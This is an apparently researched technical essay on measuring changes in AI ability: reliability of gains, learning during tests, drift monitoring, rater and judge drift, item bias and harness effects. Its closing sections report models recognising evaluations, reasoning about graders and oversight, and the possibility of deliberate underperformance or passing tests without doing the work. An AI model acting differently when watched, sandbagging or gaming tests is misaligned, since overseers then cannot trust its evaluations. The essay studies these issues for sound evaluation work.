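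Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, replied that the usual formula assumes scores are equally spread on both occasions, which gives the lowest reliability for the difference when the two tests are equally reliable. If the standard deviation doubles between March and October, the reliability of the difference in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.72. The spread may well grow in a similar way when the leading AI models pull away from the rest.

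The reliability of a gain measures how well a test separates systems that gained a lot from systems that gained little, which is not what most AI testers want to know. *Beyond classical metrics* notes that if everyone changes by the same amount, even an excellent test will look unreliable, because there are no differences to find. *The reliability paradox* describes the same problem in psychology, where researchers have favoured tasks that produce an effect in nearly everyone, and such tasks are poor at telling people apart.

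Someone monitoring one model needs the standard error of that model's change, which is √0.2, or 0.45, in the example. A fall of 1.5 would be more than three standard errors, despite the reliability of 0.5. Lord's *The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores* (1958) similarly defended unreliable differences based on how often they lead to correct judgements. If changes and errors are normally distributed, a difference with a reliability of 0.5 is right 75% of the time about whether a system gained more or less than average. That accuracy is too low to certify one system, but it is quite useful for choosing which systems to retest.

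### Change during a test and change between tests

In the framework of Truong and colleagues, every change in ability is either within-session change, which includes practice and fatigue, or between-session change, which includes further training and forgetting. In their notation,

$$\theta_{t+1} = L_\tau(\theta_t, z_t, y_t) \quad \text{within a session}, \qquad \theta_{t+s} = S_\psi(\theta_t) \quad \text{between sessions}$$

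where z is the difficulty of an item, y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and s is the length of the gap. The parameters τ and ψ set how quickly ability moves in each case.

The form of L matters a great deal. The simplest rule that Truong and colleagues offer becomes, for a Rasch item with pass probability p,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \tau(y_t - p_t)$$

Under this rule a pass raises ability and a failure lowers it. Since the system passes with probability p, the two effects cancel on average and ability wanders without tending to rise, so the rule can't describe an agent that steadily learns from its mistakes. Their other suggestions are Bayesian updating, in which each piece of evidence has a smaller effect than the last, and a rule with momentum, in which recent gains make further gains more likely.

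A language model usually loses its within-session gain when its context is cleared, but an agent that saves notes to a file can carry the gain into the next session, where it affects the ability the tester measures.

Change during sessions is hard to separate from change between them when the sessions follow a fixed schedule. Suppose every weekly session has 10 items with feedback, each item adds δ to ability, and each week between sessions adds γ. Ability then rises by 10δ + γ from the start of one session to the start of the next. If that sum is 1, the agent may have gained 0.1 per item and nothing during the week, or nothing from the items and 1 from retraining during the week. Adding more sessions on the same schedule makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't show how much comes from each source.

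Varying the schedule solves this. If a session of 20 items and the same one-week gap produce a rise of 1.8, the tester has two equations, 10δ + γ = 1 and 20δ + γ = 1.8, and can solve them to get δ = 0.08 and γ = 0.2. Varying the gap works the same way. Both methods assume the same process continues throughout, so a major update mid-experiment would invalidate the calculation.

Another remedy is to insert probes, which are items without feedback, so that the tester can measure ability while feedback isn't changing it. A third is to assume that ability changes smoothly between sessions, which rules out many possible explanations for a set of answers. But AI systems often don't change smoothly. Truong and colleagues adopt the assumption but acknowledge that a new architecture can produce a sudden jump. They also say that it is still an open problem to give a full mathematical account of when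 the two kinds of change can be separated.

Adaptive tests add another difficulty because the choice of questions depends on earlier answers. Truong and colleagues give the example of a school district whose AI tutor picks each pupil's questions. If pupils get more answers right, they may have learned more, or the tutor may have given them easier questions.

### An agent that takes notes

Assuming a fixed ability can give a misleading estimate when an agent learns during a test. For example, an agent takes 40 items of difficulty 0 and is told after each one whether it passed. It records this feedback, which raises its ability by 0.05 each time. Its ability climbs from 0 to 2 during the session, and its expected score is 71%. A tester who assumes a fixed ability converts this score to θ = 0.9, which matches the agent's ability only about halfway through the session.

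A month later the agent takes 40 new items of the same difficulty. The developer has updated it and deleted some of its notes, so its ability starts at 1.5. It again gains 2 units and scores 91%, which the tester converts to θ = 2.3.

| | During session 1 | Between sessions | During session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True change in ability | +2.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| Estimate assuming fixed ability in each session | 0 | +1.4 | 0 |
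| Average estimate with probes before and after each session | +2.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 |

The fixed-ability estimate credits the developer with an improvement of 1.4 units when the update in fact made the agent worse. The item-by-item answers do contain a clue, since the expected pass rate in the first session rises from 56% on the first ten items to 85% on the last ten. From that rise a tester could estimate how quickly the agent learns. But the estimate depends on the assumed form of learning, and it goes wrong if the later items happen to be easier than the tester thought. (Randomising the order of the items for each run takes care of the second problem.)

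Probes require much less theory but many items. A block of 25 probes, well matched to the agent's ability, gives a standard error of 0.4, so the difference between two blocks has a standard error of 0.57. That is precise enough to detect the gain of 2 units during a session, but not the loss of 0.5 between sessions. The tester would need about 130 probes per block to make that loss twice the standard error of the difference.

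Probes can also change the ability they measure. An agent may write down a useful method while solving a problem, even if nobody tells it whether its answer was right. If testers can copy the agent together with its notes, they can give the probes to the copy and then delete it, which leaves the original unchanged. They can also make as many copies as they need to reach the required precision.

The right ability to report depends on the claim. For a customer who starts every job with an empty memory, it is the ability of 0 at the start of the first session. The later values are more relevant to a customer who will keep one agent working for months, provided the job supplies feedback as the test did.

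### Three models of a moving ability

When a tester has many test dates, the choice of model determines how much each result affects the estimates for other dates. A random walk assumes that ability takes a small, unpredictable step between tests:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0, q)$$

Political scientists have used this model to track the views of US Supreme Court justices. Its behaviour depends on q, the variance of the steps. Suppose a monthly test of an AI model has a standard error of 0.3 and the typical step is 0.1. After enough tests, the estimate moves 28% of the way towards each new result. If the AI model's ability then suddenly falls by 1, the estimate will on average have fallen by only 0.63 after three more tests. With a typical step of 0.5, the estimate moves 78% of the way each month and follows the fall quickly, but its standard error is 0.27 instead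 of 0.16, little better than the 0.3 from using the latest score alone.

A Gaussian process describes the whole path at once. It assumes that abilities at nearby dates are similar, for example through

$$\text{Cov}\big(\theta(s), \theta(t)\big) = v\, e^{-(s-t)^2 / 2\ell^2}$$

where v sets the overall variation and ℓ how long the similarity lasts. The model can handle irregular test dates, and it uses later results as well as earlier ones to estimate the ability on a given day. With ℓ at three months, abilities one month apart have a correlation of 0.95. That suits a system under continuous training. It suits an overnight update badly, because the fitted curve spreads the fall over several months and begins to decline before the update has happened.

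A change-point model assumes instead that ability stays constant until some date c and then jumps:

$$\theta(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_{\text{before}} & t < c \\ \theta_{\text{after}} & t \ge c \end{cases}$$

If the developer announces the date of a change, the tester can compare the average of all the results before it with the average of all the results after it. With six monthly tests on each side, the estimated jump has a standard error of 0.17. If the date is unknown, the tester has to search for it, and the largest difference among the eleven possible dates will often be sizeable by chance.

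Steps are the natural choice for a commercial model released in dated versions, like the GPT-3.5 series in the first section. A smooth curve between June and November would describe intermediate versions that never existed. Random walks and Gaussian processes make more sense for systems that learn continually, or for a company's best available model when releases are frequent and small.

Truong and colleagues report fitting five models, including Gaussian-process and change-point versions, to over 3 million submissions by 3,286 undergraduates to 396 programming problems, but they don't say which model predicted best. They propose registering forecasts of future AI performance and scoring them later, which would be a fairer way to compare the models than checking how well each fits past data.

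In a simulation, Truong and colleagues compared giving 90 items in three sessions of 30 with giving them in six sessions of 15. The six sessions tracked changes in ability more closely, but each gave a less precise estimate. With well-matched items, the standard error per session rises from 0.37 to 0.52. More frequent, smaller tests are therefore better for finding when ability changed, while fewer, larger tests are better for measuring it on a date chosen in advance.

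### Monitoring a model that may change without notice

A company that builds a product on someone else's model often can't see when the developer updates it. The obvious precaution is to run a test every week and look for a statistically significant drop. If each weekly test uses a fresh sample of items, a known baseline and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in k weeks is

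$$1 - 0.95^k$$

Testing each week's results separately at the 5% significance level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm after 12 weeks and a 93% chance after a year. Testing all the results so far each week slows the rise, since consecutive totals overlap, but the chance still reaches about 19% after ten tests and 32% after fifty, and it approaches certainty with enough tests. Staff who have investigated several false alarms will probably start to ignore the real ones.

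A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, no matter when the tester stops. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value only if the tester chose the sample size in advance.

One way to build such a guarantee is to treat the monitoring as a bet. Suppose a model passed 80% of the items at launch, and the tester wants to know if the rate falls to 70%. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each item by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for a pass and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for a failure. If the pass rate is still 80%, the stake doesn't grow on average, because

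$$0.8 \times 0.875 + 0.2 \times 1.5 = 1$$

An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the chance that such a stake ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every item, raise an alarm at 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If the pass rate is 70% from the start, the alarm takes about 106 items on average. Running a bet of this kind against every possible pass rate, and keeping the rates for which the stake has never reached 20, produces a confidence sequence. The guarantee makes the intervals wider than ordinary ones, by a factor of about 1.5 for one common construction at the sample size where it works best.

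The bet is poor at detecting late changes. Over a year of normal performance at 100 items a week, the stake shrinks to almost nothing. If the pass rate then falls to 70%, it takes about 49 weeks to recover the losses and trigger the alarm.

The standard remedy is the cumulative sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up the logarithms of the same ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

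$$C_t = \max\big(0,\; C_{t-1} + \ln r_t\big)$$

Here r is 0.875 or 1.5, as before, and the tester raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold h. A long good period no longer delays a later alarm. However, the lifetime guarantee is lost, and the test will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. The tester controls how often this happens by choosing h, since the average wait for a false alarm is at least $e^h$ items. A threshold of 9.2 makes that wait at least about 10,000 items, or about two years at 100 items a week, and detects a fall to 70% in about 330 items, a little over three weeks. This test is usually better for monitoring a deployed model, while the confidence sequence is more useful for estimating the ability of one fixed version as results come in.

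These guarantees assume that the tester draws items at random from a large bank and keeps the harness the same. Live customer requests are unsuitable because customers may start asking harder questions. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, so before blaming the developer, the tester should send the same items through the same harness to a model whose weights nobody can have altered. If that model's score has dropped too, the problem is probably in the harness or the scorer.

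### When people's standards rise

Human scorers can change a lot. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, declare a tie or reject both as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of frozen models, meaning dated versions or models with fixed published weights.

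For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), or about 21 points a year, from an average of 17.1%. If a tester had converted acceptance into log-odds, as in the Rasch model, an average pair would have seemed to lose about one unit of ability in a year, even though neither model had changed.

The annual figure is extrapolated from fairly short observations, since half the votes are on pairs judged over about two months or less. Pairs with at least six months of votes show a slower rise of 1.10 points a month, or 13 a year. The direction is hardly in doubt, though, because all 14 pairs with enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 had more rejections in 2024, and their combined rejection share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

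Chen and colleagues explain a rejection with a simple threshold model. Let $q_a$ and $q_b$ be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r the lowest quality the voter accepts:

$$\text{both rejected} \iff \max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

A rise in r increases rejections but needn't change which answer is better. The 2024 votes fit this well, since the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). That share fell during 2023, when the site had few votes and few models, so the evidence for a stable ranking comes mostly from the later months.

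Voters who returned to the site became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so changes in who voted can't alone explain the trend. Newcomers in later months were also harsher from their first vote. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next, so their standards seem to rise slowly with experience of AI in general. We can't tell from the votes whether people demanded more or noticed more faults.

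Harder questions could also explain the trend. Adjusting for language, subject, difficulty labels and conversation length lowered it only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. But those characteristics explained just 2% of the variation in rejections within pairs, so they may be poor measures of what makes a question hard for a particular model. The most direct check used questions that people asked repeatedly. It gave an estimate of 1.61 points a month, but the standard error of 0.96 was too large to confirm or rule out this explanation.

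Rising standards can hide real progress. By August 2024, the average model on the site had an expected score of about 78% against the average model of May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet rejections made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end.

Comparative votes offer some protection, but less than the stable ranking suggests. When a voter rejects both answers, the study's main ratings give each model half a win. Based on the study's averages, the stronger model in a typical pair would score about 61% under this rule at first but 57% a year later, because voters reject both answers more often. Its lead on a chess-style rating scale would shrink from roughly 75 points to 52, even though voters who chose a winner preferred it as often as before. Leaving out these rejections prevents them from shrinking the lead.

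### Frozen reference models

Testers can correct for drift in the scorers by keeping some unchanged models in the test and measuring the drift on them. Chen and colleagues tried this with 18 frozen models. Before any correction, 17 of them showed a significant rise in rejections, averaging 1.40 points a month, so a company that looked only at its own model would probably have concluded that the model was getting worse. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a significant rise and one a significant fall.

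This correction works whether voters became stricter or their questions became harder, as long as the change affects all models alike. That makes it more useful than an explanation of the drift, but its success is not evidence for either explanation.

The correction also adds noise. Suppose rejections of a company's model rise from 15% to 25% while those of a frozen reference model rise from 17% to 26%. The net change is 1 point, but with 1,000 votes behind each of the four percentages, the standard error of that change is about 2.5 points. An old reference also stops being useful once people reject it nearly every time, because its results can no longer show a further rise in standards. The tester therefore has to add newer references while the old ones still work. Models with published weights make the safest references because no company can withdraw them.

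Testers shouldn't assume that standards always rise. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The raters weren't told that one human-written idea appeared in both rounds. Its average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, though the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01. Individual ratings were much less stable, with a reliability of 0.59. A single rater's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the rater's opinion had changed.

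Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The apparent improvement disappeared when they subtracted the change in each researcher's rating of the repeated idea. The study therefore did not establish an improvement, but a modest one would have been hard to detect, because the correction alone has a standard error of about 0.28 points and nearly half the ideas in the second round had already appeared in the first. Several repeated ideas per researcher would have given a much better correction than one.

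### When the judge is an AI model

An AI judge can change overnight when its developer updates it. With r(t) for the judge's severity and b for the difficulty of the task, a simple model of its verdicts is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})} = \theta(t) - b - r(t)$$

The verdicts depend on θ(t) − r(t), so a system that improves by one unit and a judge that becomes one unit more lenient produce the same data. Truong and colleagues call this the purest case of two changing systems that a tester has to model together. Psychometricians have methods for estimating the severity of human essay markers, but Truong and colleagues know of no systematic use of them for AI judges. They argue that drift in AI judges is a problem but don't measure how large it is, and the Arena figures don't measure it either because they come from human voters.

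Rescoring stored answers with the new judge, as the first section described, works like a frozen reference and also holds the questions fixed, but the result depends on which answers are stored. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and after an update it accepts 20% of wrong ones. The score of a reference system that is right half the time rises from 52.5% to 57.5%. The score of a strong system that is right 90% of the time rises only from 86.5% to 87.5%, because fewer of its answers are wrong. If the tester subtracts the reference's 5-point rise from the strong system's new score, an unchanged system appears to have lost 4 points. The stored answers should therefore include some from systems about as strong as the one under test, or the tester should estimate the judge's two error rates separately.

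A tester can avoid updates by using a judge with fixed weights, but a fixed judge can still become less accurate as the tested systems change. Some AI judges prefer longer answers, for instance, so a new system that writes more may gain points without being right more often. The tester can't detect this with old stored answers, so human reviewers have to check a sample of the newest ones. The reviewers should also rejudge some answers from earlier rounds, so that the tester can see whether the reviewers' standards have changed.

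## Does a higher score mean that the ability has grown?

Suppose a new system scores much higher on a test than its predecessor, and the scorer hasn't changed. A tester who links tests through anchor items (questions the tests share) will report the difference as growth in ability. This assumes measurement invariance, meaning that each anchor item measures the same ability in the same way for both systems. People who want to keep replacing questions doubt this, because the new system has had more chances to train on an old question or thousands like it. Both sides accept that scores are comparable only when measurement invariance holds, but they disagree about how often it does.

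### Differential item functioning

The usual check on a single item adds a group term to the Rasch model:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b + \gamma g)$$

Here g is 0 for older systems and 1 for newer ones. If γ is zero, the item relates to ability in the same way in both groups. If γ is 1, a newer system's odds of passing are 2.7 times those of an equally able older system. When their ability equals the item's difficulty, the newer system has a 73% chance of passing and the older one has a 50% chance. The tester estimates γ and checks whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain. An item can also become better or worse at separating strong systems from weak ones. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes a weaker condition, metric invariance, which requires items to track the trait equally closely in both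 groups but lets them be easier in one.

The check needs many systems. With 100 in each group, all near the item's difficulty, an effect of γ = 1 is about 3.3 standard errors from zero. With 11 in each group, the same effect is only 1.1 standard errors from zero, and the tester would usually miss it. Long tests have the opposite problem of false alarms, since checking 14,000 items at the 5% level flags about 700 sound ones by chance.

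A more basic problem is that the answers alone don't determine γ. Suppose newer systems find eight of ten anchor items 2 units easier than older systems did, and the other two no easier. The newer systems may have improved by 2 units, and something is wrong with the other two items. Or they may not have improved, and the eight items have leaked. The answers fit both explanations equally well, as they do when a leak affects a whole test. Testers usually assume that most items are sound, which favours growth. They don't need to know in advance which items are sound, and *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) addresses that case. But they have to assume something, and advocates of renewal reject the assumption that most items are sound.

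The check also compares systems of equal ability, and two generations may have few of them. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) has a similar problem comparing languages. Language affects a model's overall performance, so it is unclear what equal ability in two languages would mean. Across generations, the best model of 2023 may match only a small model of 2026, and γ then reflects differences in size as well as date.

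Nor does a nonzero γ have to be a fault in the item. A generation trained heavily on programming may find the algorithmic questions in a mathematics test easier than its general mathematical ability would suggest. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) allows for this by placing models and items on a map:

$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert$$

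where β is the item's easiness and the last term is the distance between model m and item i. Two models with similar totals can then do well on different groups of questions. If a model sits 0.5 units from one group of items and 2 units from another equally easy group, its odds of passing are 4.5 times as high on the first. A rise in score that comes from a few such groups is real growth, though in something narrower than the name of the test implies.

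### The few studies of invariance

There is little evidence on how often invariance holds for language models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) described the issue as largely unaddressed, and the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) called the search for differential item functioning across model families "still nascent".

The evidence from personality questionnaires is discouraging. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had models answer a 44-item questionnaire in the role of particular people. When the models had only those people's demographic details, 16 to 22 items tracked the trait differently between the two models in each of six pairs. But a model playing someone else isn't showing an ability, so this result is weak evidence about tests of mathematics or coding.

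The most thorough study of ability tests is *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026). It used the item-by-item results of thousands of open models from five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks. Zheng and Yang divided the models' owners into two equal groups. Using the first group's models, they estimated each model's abilities, allowing for many separate ones, and then looked for items that some families still passed more often than those abilities would predict. They kept the half of the items where this family difference was smallest, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and scored the second group's models on those items.

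The overall rankings barely changed. Only 2.5–4.2% of pairs of models from different families swapped places. Pairs that started within one percentage point of each other swapped far more often. On four of the benchmarks, these close pairs also swapped far more often than they did when Zheng and Yang chose half the items at random.

| Benchmark | Pairs within one point | Swapped, items with small family effects | Swapped, random items |
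|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, then, a lead of under one point over another family's model is little better than chance at showing which model is more able. Family effects don't explain all of this, because closely matched models from the same family also swapped places about 10 percentage points more often than under random selection. The family effects seem real, since they reappeared in the other half of the owners. But two AI annotators that compared the affected questions with matched ones found no kind of content that explained the effects, and no family gained on every benchmark. Zheng and Yang warn that some of the effects may be differences in ability that their statistical model missed, and they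 don't recommend deleting the affected questions.

These results are fairly reassuring about large gains. If a fifth of the items have γ = 1 in favour of newer systems, the newer systems' score rises by at most about 4.9 points without any growth in ability. If half of those items favour older systems instead, the effects roughly cancel. A gain of 20 points without growth in ability would require a bias in the same direction on most items, such as one caused by a widespread leak.

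Comparisons between generations of models matter more here than comparisons between families, however. The closest work on generations that Zheng and Yang cite is a course project by a Stanford student, Keao Xu. Other studies have followed scores from version to version without testing invariance. *The Moving Target* (2026) made 40 comparisons between successive generations of open chat models on benchmarks of trustworthiness. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 points, while a rough calculation put the change expected by chance at 2.2 points, and 47.5% of the changes were declines.

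An average can also hide most of the changes on individual items. A 2-point gain on 1,000 items might mean that the new version passes 20 items it used to fail and loses none, or that it passes 120 it used to fail and fails 100 it used to pass. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) proposes running each version several times on every item and identifying the items that changed by more than the noise between runs. With ten runs per version, a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 90% on one item is 2.2 standard errors. That is enough to notice if the item was chosen beforehand, but not if it was picked for having the largest change among 1,000 items, since some would change that much by chance.

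The same paper reports that GPT-4's accuracy in recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in 2023, whereas the news report in the first section gave a fall from 98% to 2%. A model that had come to answer "not prime" almost every time could produce both final figures, if the test with the 2% score contained mostly primes and the test with the 51% score contained an even mixture of primes and non-primes.

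### One model, two harnesses

Even when the test items are sound, a score can rise because of the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for the model, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

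The headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. ARC Prize's full results separate the two influences:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
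| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The choice of harness changes the score by 36 to 81 points, depending on the effort. Effort seems to matter little in the Provider Adapter harness, but scores there are too close to 100% to show much of a difference. A tester who used only that harness would find the test saturated.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. A like-for-like comparison uses Astra's score on the same harness, 62.7%, which is still a huge gain.

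### Dividing a gain between model and harness

To find out how much of a gain belongs to the model, the tester runs both models in both harnesses:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 60% | 80% |

Someone who sees only the first and last results, 40% and 80%, will report a gain of 40 points. The new model gains 20 points in the old harness, and the new harness adds 10 points to the old model. Together these would bring the score to 70%. The remaining 10 points come from the combination, because the new model makes better use of the new harness than the old model does:

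$$80 - 40 = \underbrace{(60-40)}_{\text{model: }20} + \underbrace{(50-40)}_{\text{harness: }10} + \underbrace{(80-60-50+40)}_{\text{combination: }10}$$

Crediting the last 10 points to either the model or the harness would be arbitrary, because they would go to whichever one the tester replaced second. These points are also the hardest part of the gain to measure, since the estimate includes the noise of all four results. With 200 items and independent runs, its standard error is 6.7 points, and the tester would need about 360 items for 10 points to be twice the standard error.

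For ARC-AGI-3, one of the four results is missing, Sol's score in the Provider Adapter harness. At max effort, Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness and Astra scored 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness, a difference of 90.8 points. The change of model accounts for 54.9 of those points in the Standard harness. We would need Sol's missing score on the same games to divide the other 35.9 between the change of harness and the combination of the two changes. The nearest substitute is OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which used the public games. The official harness had discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. If Sol gained the same 25 points on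 the official games, the harness accounts for 25 of the 35.9 points and the combination for 11. If its score rose by the same factor instead, the harness accounts for about 15 points and the combination for about 21. In both cases, the model accounts for the largest share of the total difference.

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and that a truly general system should cope with it. OpenAI replies that its settings are the ones people actually use. Both are right, for different purposes. A customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's settings should care about the score they produce, but tracking progress requires a harness that doesn't change.

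But a fixed harness can be unfair to some generations of models. If a developer trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, a harness that discards it will hold those models back more than older ones. METR found an effect of this sort when it changed its testing software. On the old tasks, the change lowered the time horizons of GPT-4o and o3 and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A harness, like a test item, can work differently for different systems, and this appears in the two-by-two design as a combination effect.

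Searching for good settings can itself inflate a gain. If a developer tries six equally good settings on the new model, each with a random error of 2 points, and reports the best result, that score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. A fair comparison requires the same search on the old model. TNW reports that after Astra's launch OpenAI raised Sol's published score on ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score reflects a reasoning level that isn't commercially available in Sol, and it roughly doubles the baseline for judging Astra.

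The same design should also cover updates to an AI judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had models grade essays and compared versions across five updates. In all five, the judge's severity changed by more than chance would explain, sometimes in opposite directions within one company's series. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference scores, the update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered agreement by roughly 0.09 to 0.13, while an update to Amazon's Nova raised it by 0.12 to 0.17. A tester can rescore both models' stored answers with both judges and divide the gain as above.

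### When the model recognises the test

A model may also act differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness." The simplest way to measure it is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported the best-known figures in September 2025. The figures come from a stage of training OpenAI's model o3 that aimed only to improve its abilities, before any safety training. Some of the tests measured alignment, which is roughly whether a model behaves as its developer intends. On these, according to OpenAI's March 2026 account, the share of cases in which o3 remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. Broader reasoning about graders and oversight increased on both kinds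 of test.

Other models hardly ever make such remarks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) collected 3,000 answers from each of six open-weight models on a test called MASK, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. But a lack of remarks is only weak evidence that a model is unaware. Anthropic found significant awareness in Claude Mythos 5 that the model did not always express. Training can also remove the remarks without removing the awareness. In one of o3's alignment tests, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7% between the end of the ability training and release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had started to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to mention the test.

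A second method is to ask models about transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange met a real need. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's other models.

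There are reasons to doubt this trend. Anthropic's series runs from a Haiku to an Opus model, so model size increases along with release date. Three quarters of the test transcripts were chats, compared with just over half of the real ones, so a rule that labelled every chat a test would already score 0.60. Li and colleagues also found that questions chosen for one model can understate another's awareness by up to 0.08, which is more than the rise from OpenAI's oldest model to its newest (0.78 to 0.83). They therefore chose the questions separately for each model. In addition, 11% of the variation in the answers depended on which model had written the real-use transcripts.

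Neither method shows whether awareness changes behaviour. To find out, developers can suppress the internal activity that represents "this is a test" and run the test again. According to Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic did this with that model and saw modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour.

### Tests of behaviour and tests of ability

Let q be the share of test cases that a model recognises, and let r be its rate of misbehaviour when it is aware or unaware of the test. The rate the tester observes is

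$$r_{\text{observed}} = (1-q)\,r_{\text{unaware}} + q\,r_{\text{aware}}$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% when it does. If the share of tests it recognizes rises from 2% to 20.6%, the observed rate of misbehavior falls from 9.8% to 8.4%. If it recognizes 90% of tests, the observed rate is 2.8%, even though the model still misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test. The lower rate could be mistaken for a great improvement in safety.

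The actual effect seems to be smaller so far. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour. During o3's ability training, awareness rose tenfold, yet misbehaviour rose or stayed about the same on many of the alignment tests. The bias could even run the other way. As Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave badly because it has noticed that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The worry remains for later models, and Anthropic mentions "concerning hints" related to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8.

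Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters less when the test measures ability. A model that tries equally hard on a test and on real work gets the same score whether or not it can tell them apart. But the score will be too high if the model uses its knowledge of the test to pass without doing the work, and too low if it deliberately does worse than it can.

The check for differential item functioning also can't detect a model's awareness that it is being tested. If newer models recognise a whole safety test more often, their answers to every item shift in the same direction, and the shift looks like a change in the trait. New questions don't help either, unless they are also harder to recognise as a test.

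### Evidence that would settle the dispute

If linking is valid, the gap between an old model and a new one, measured in log-odds, should be the same on old items as on fresh ones that neither model could have seen. Critics of linking expect this prediction to fail. The same comparison can reveal a leak, but it needs many items. Suppose the old model scores 40% on the old items and 30% on the fresh ones, while the new model scores 80% and 55%. The gap shrinks from 1.79 to 1.05, so about two fifths of the apparent growth was confined to the old items. If the items within each set are about equally hard, this shortfall is 3.8 standard errors with 500 items per set, but only 1.7 with 100.

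The tester should run several models from each generation in both the old harness and the new one, because an odd result from a single pair might be peculiar to either model. If the extra difficulty of the fresh items varies among the old models by more than chance would explain, no single correction will put the two sets of items on one scale, and the critics are right about those items. If it doesn't, and the gap between the old and new models remains in both harnesses, there is little reason left to doubt that the ability has grown.

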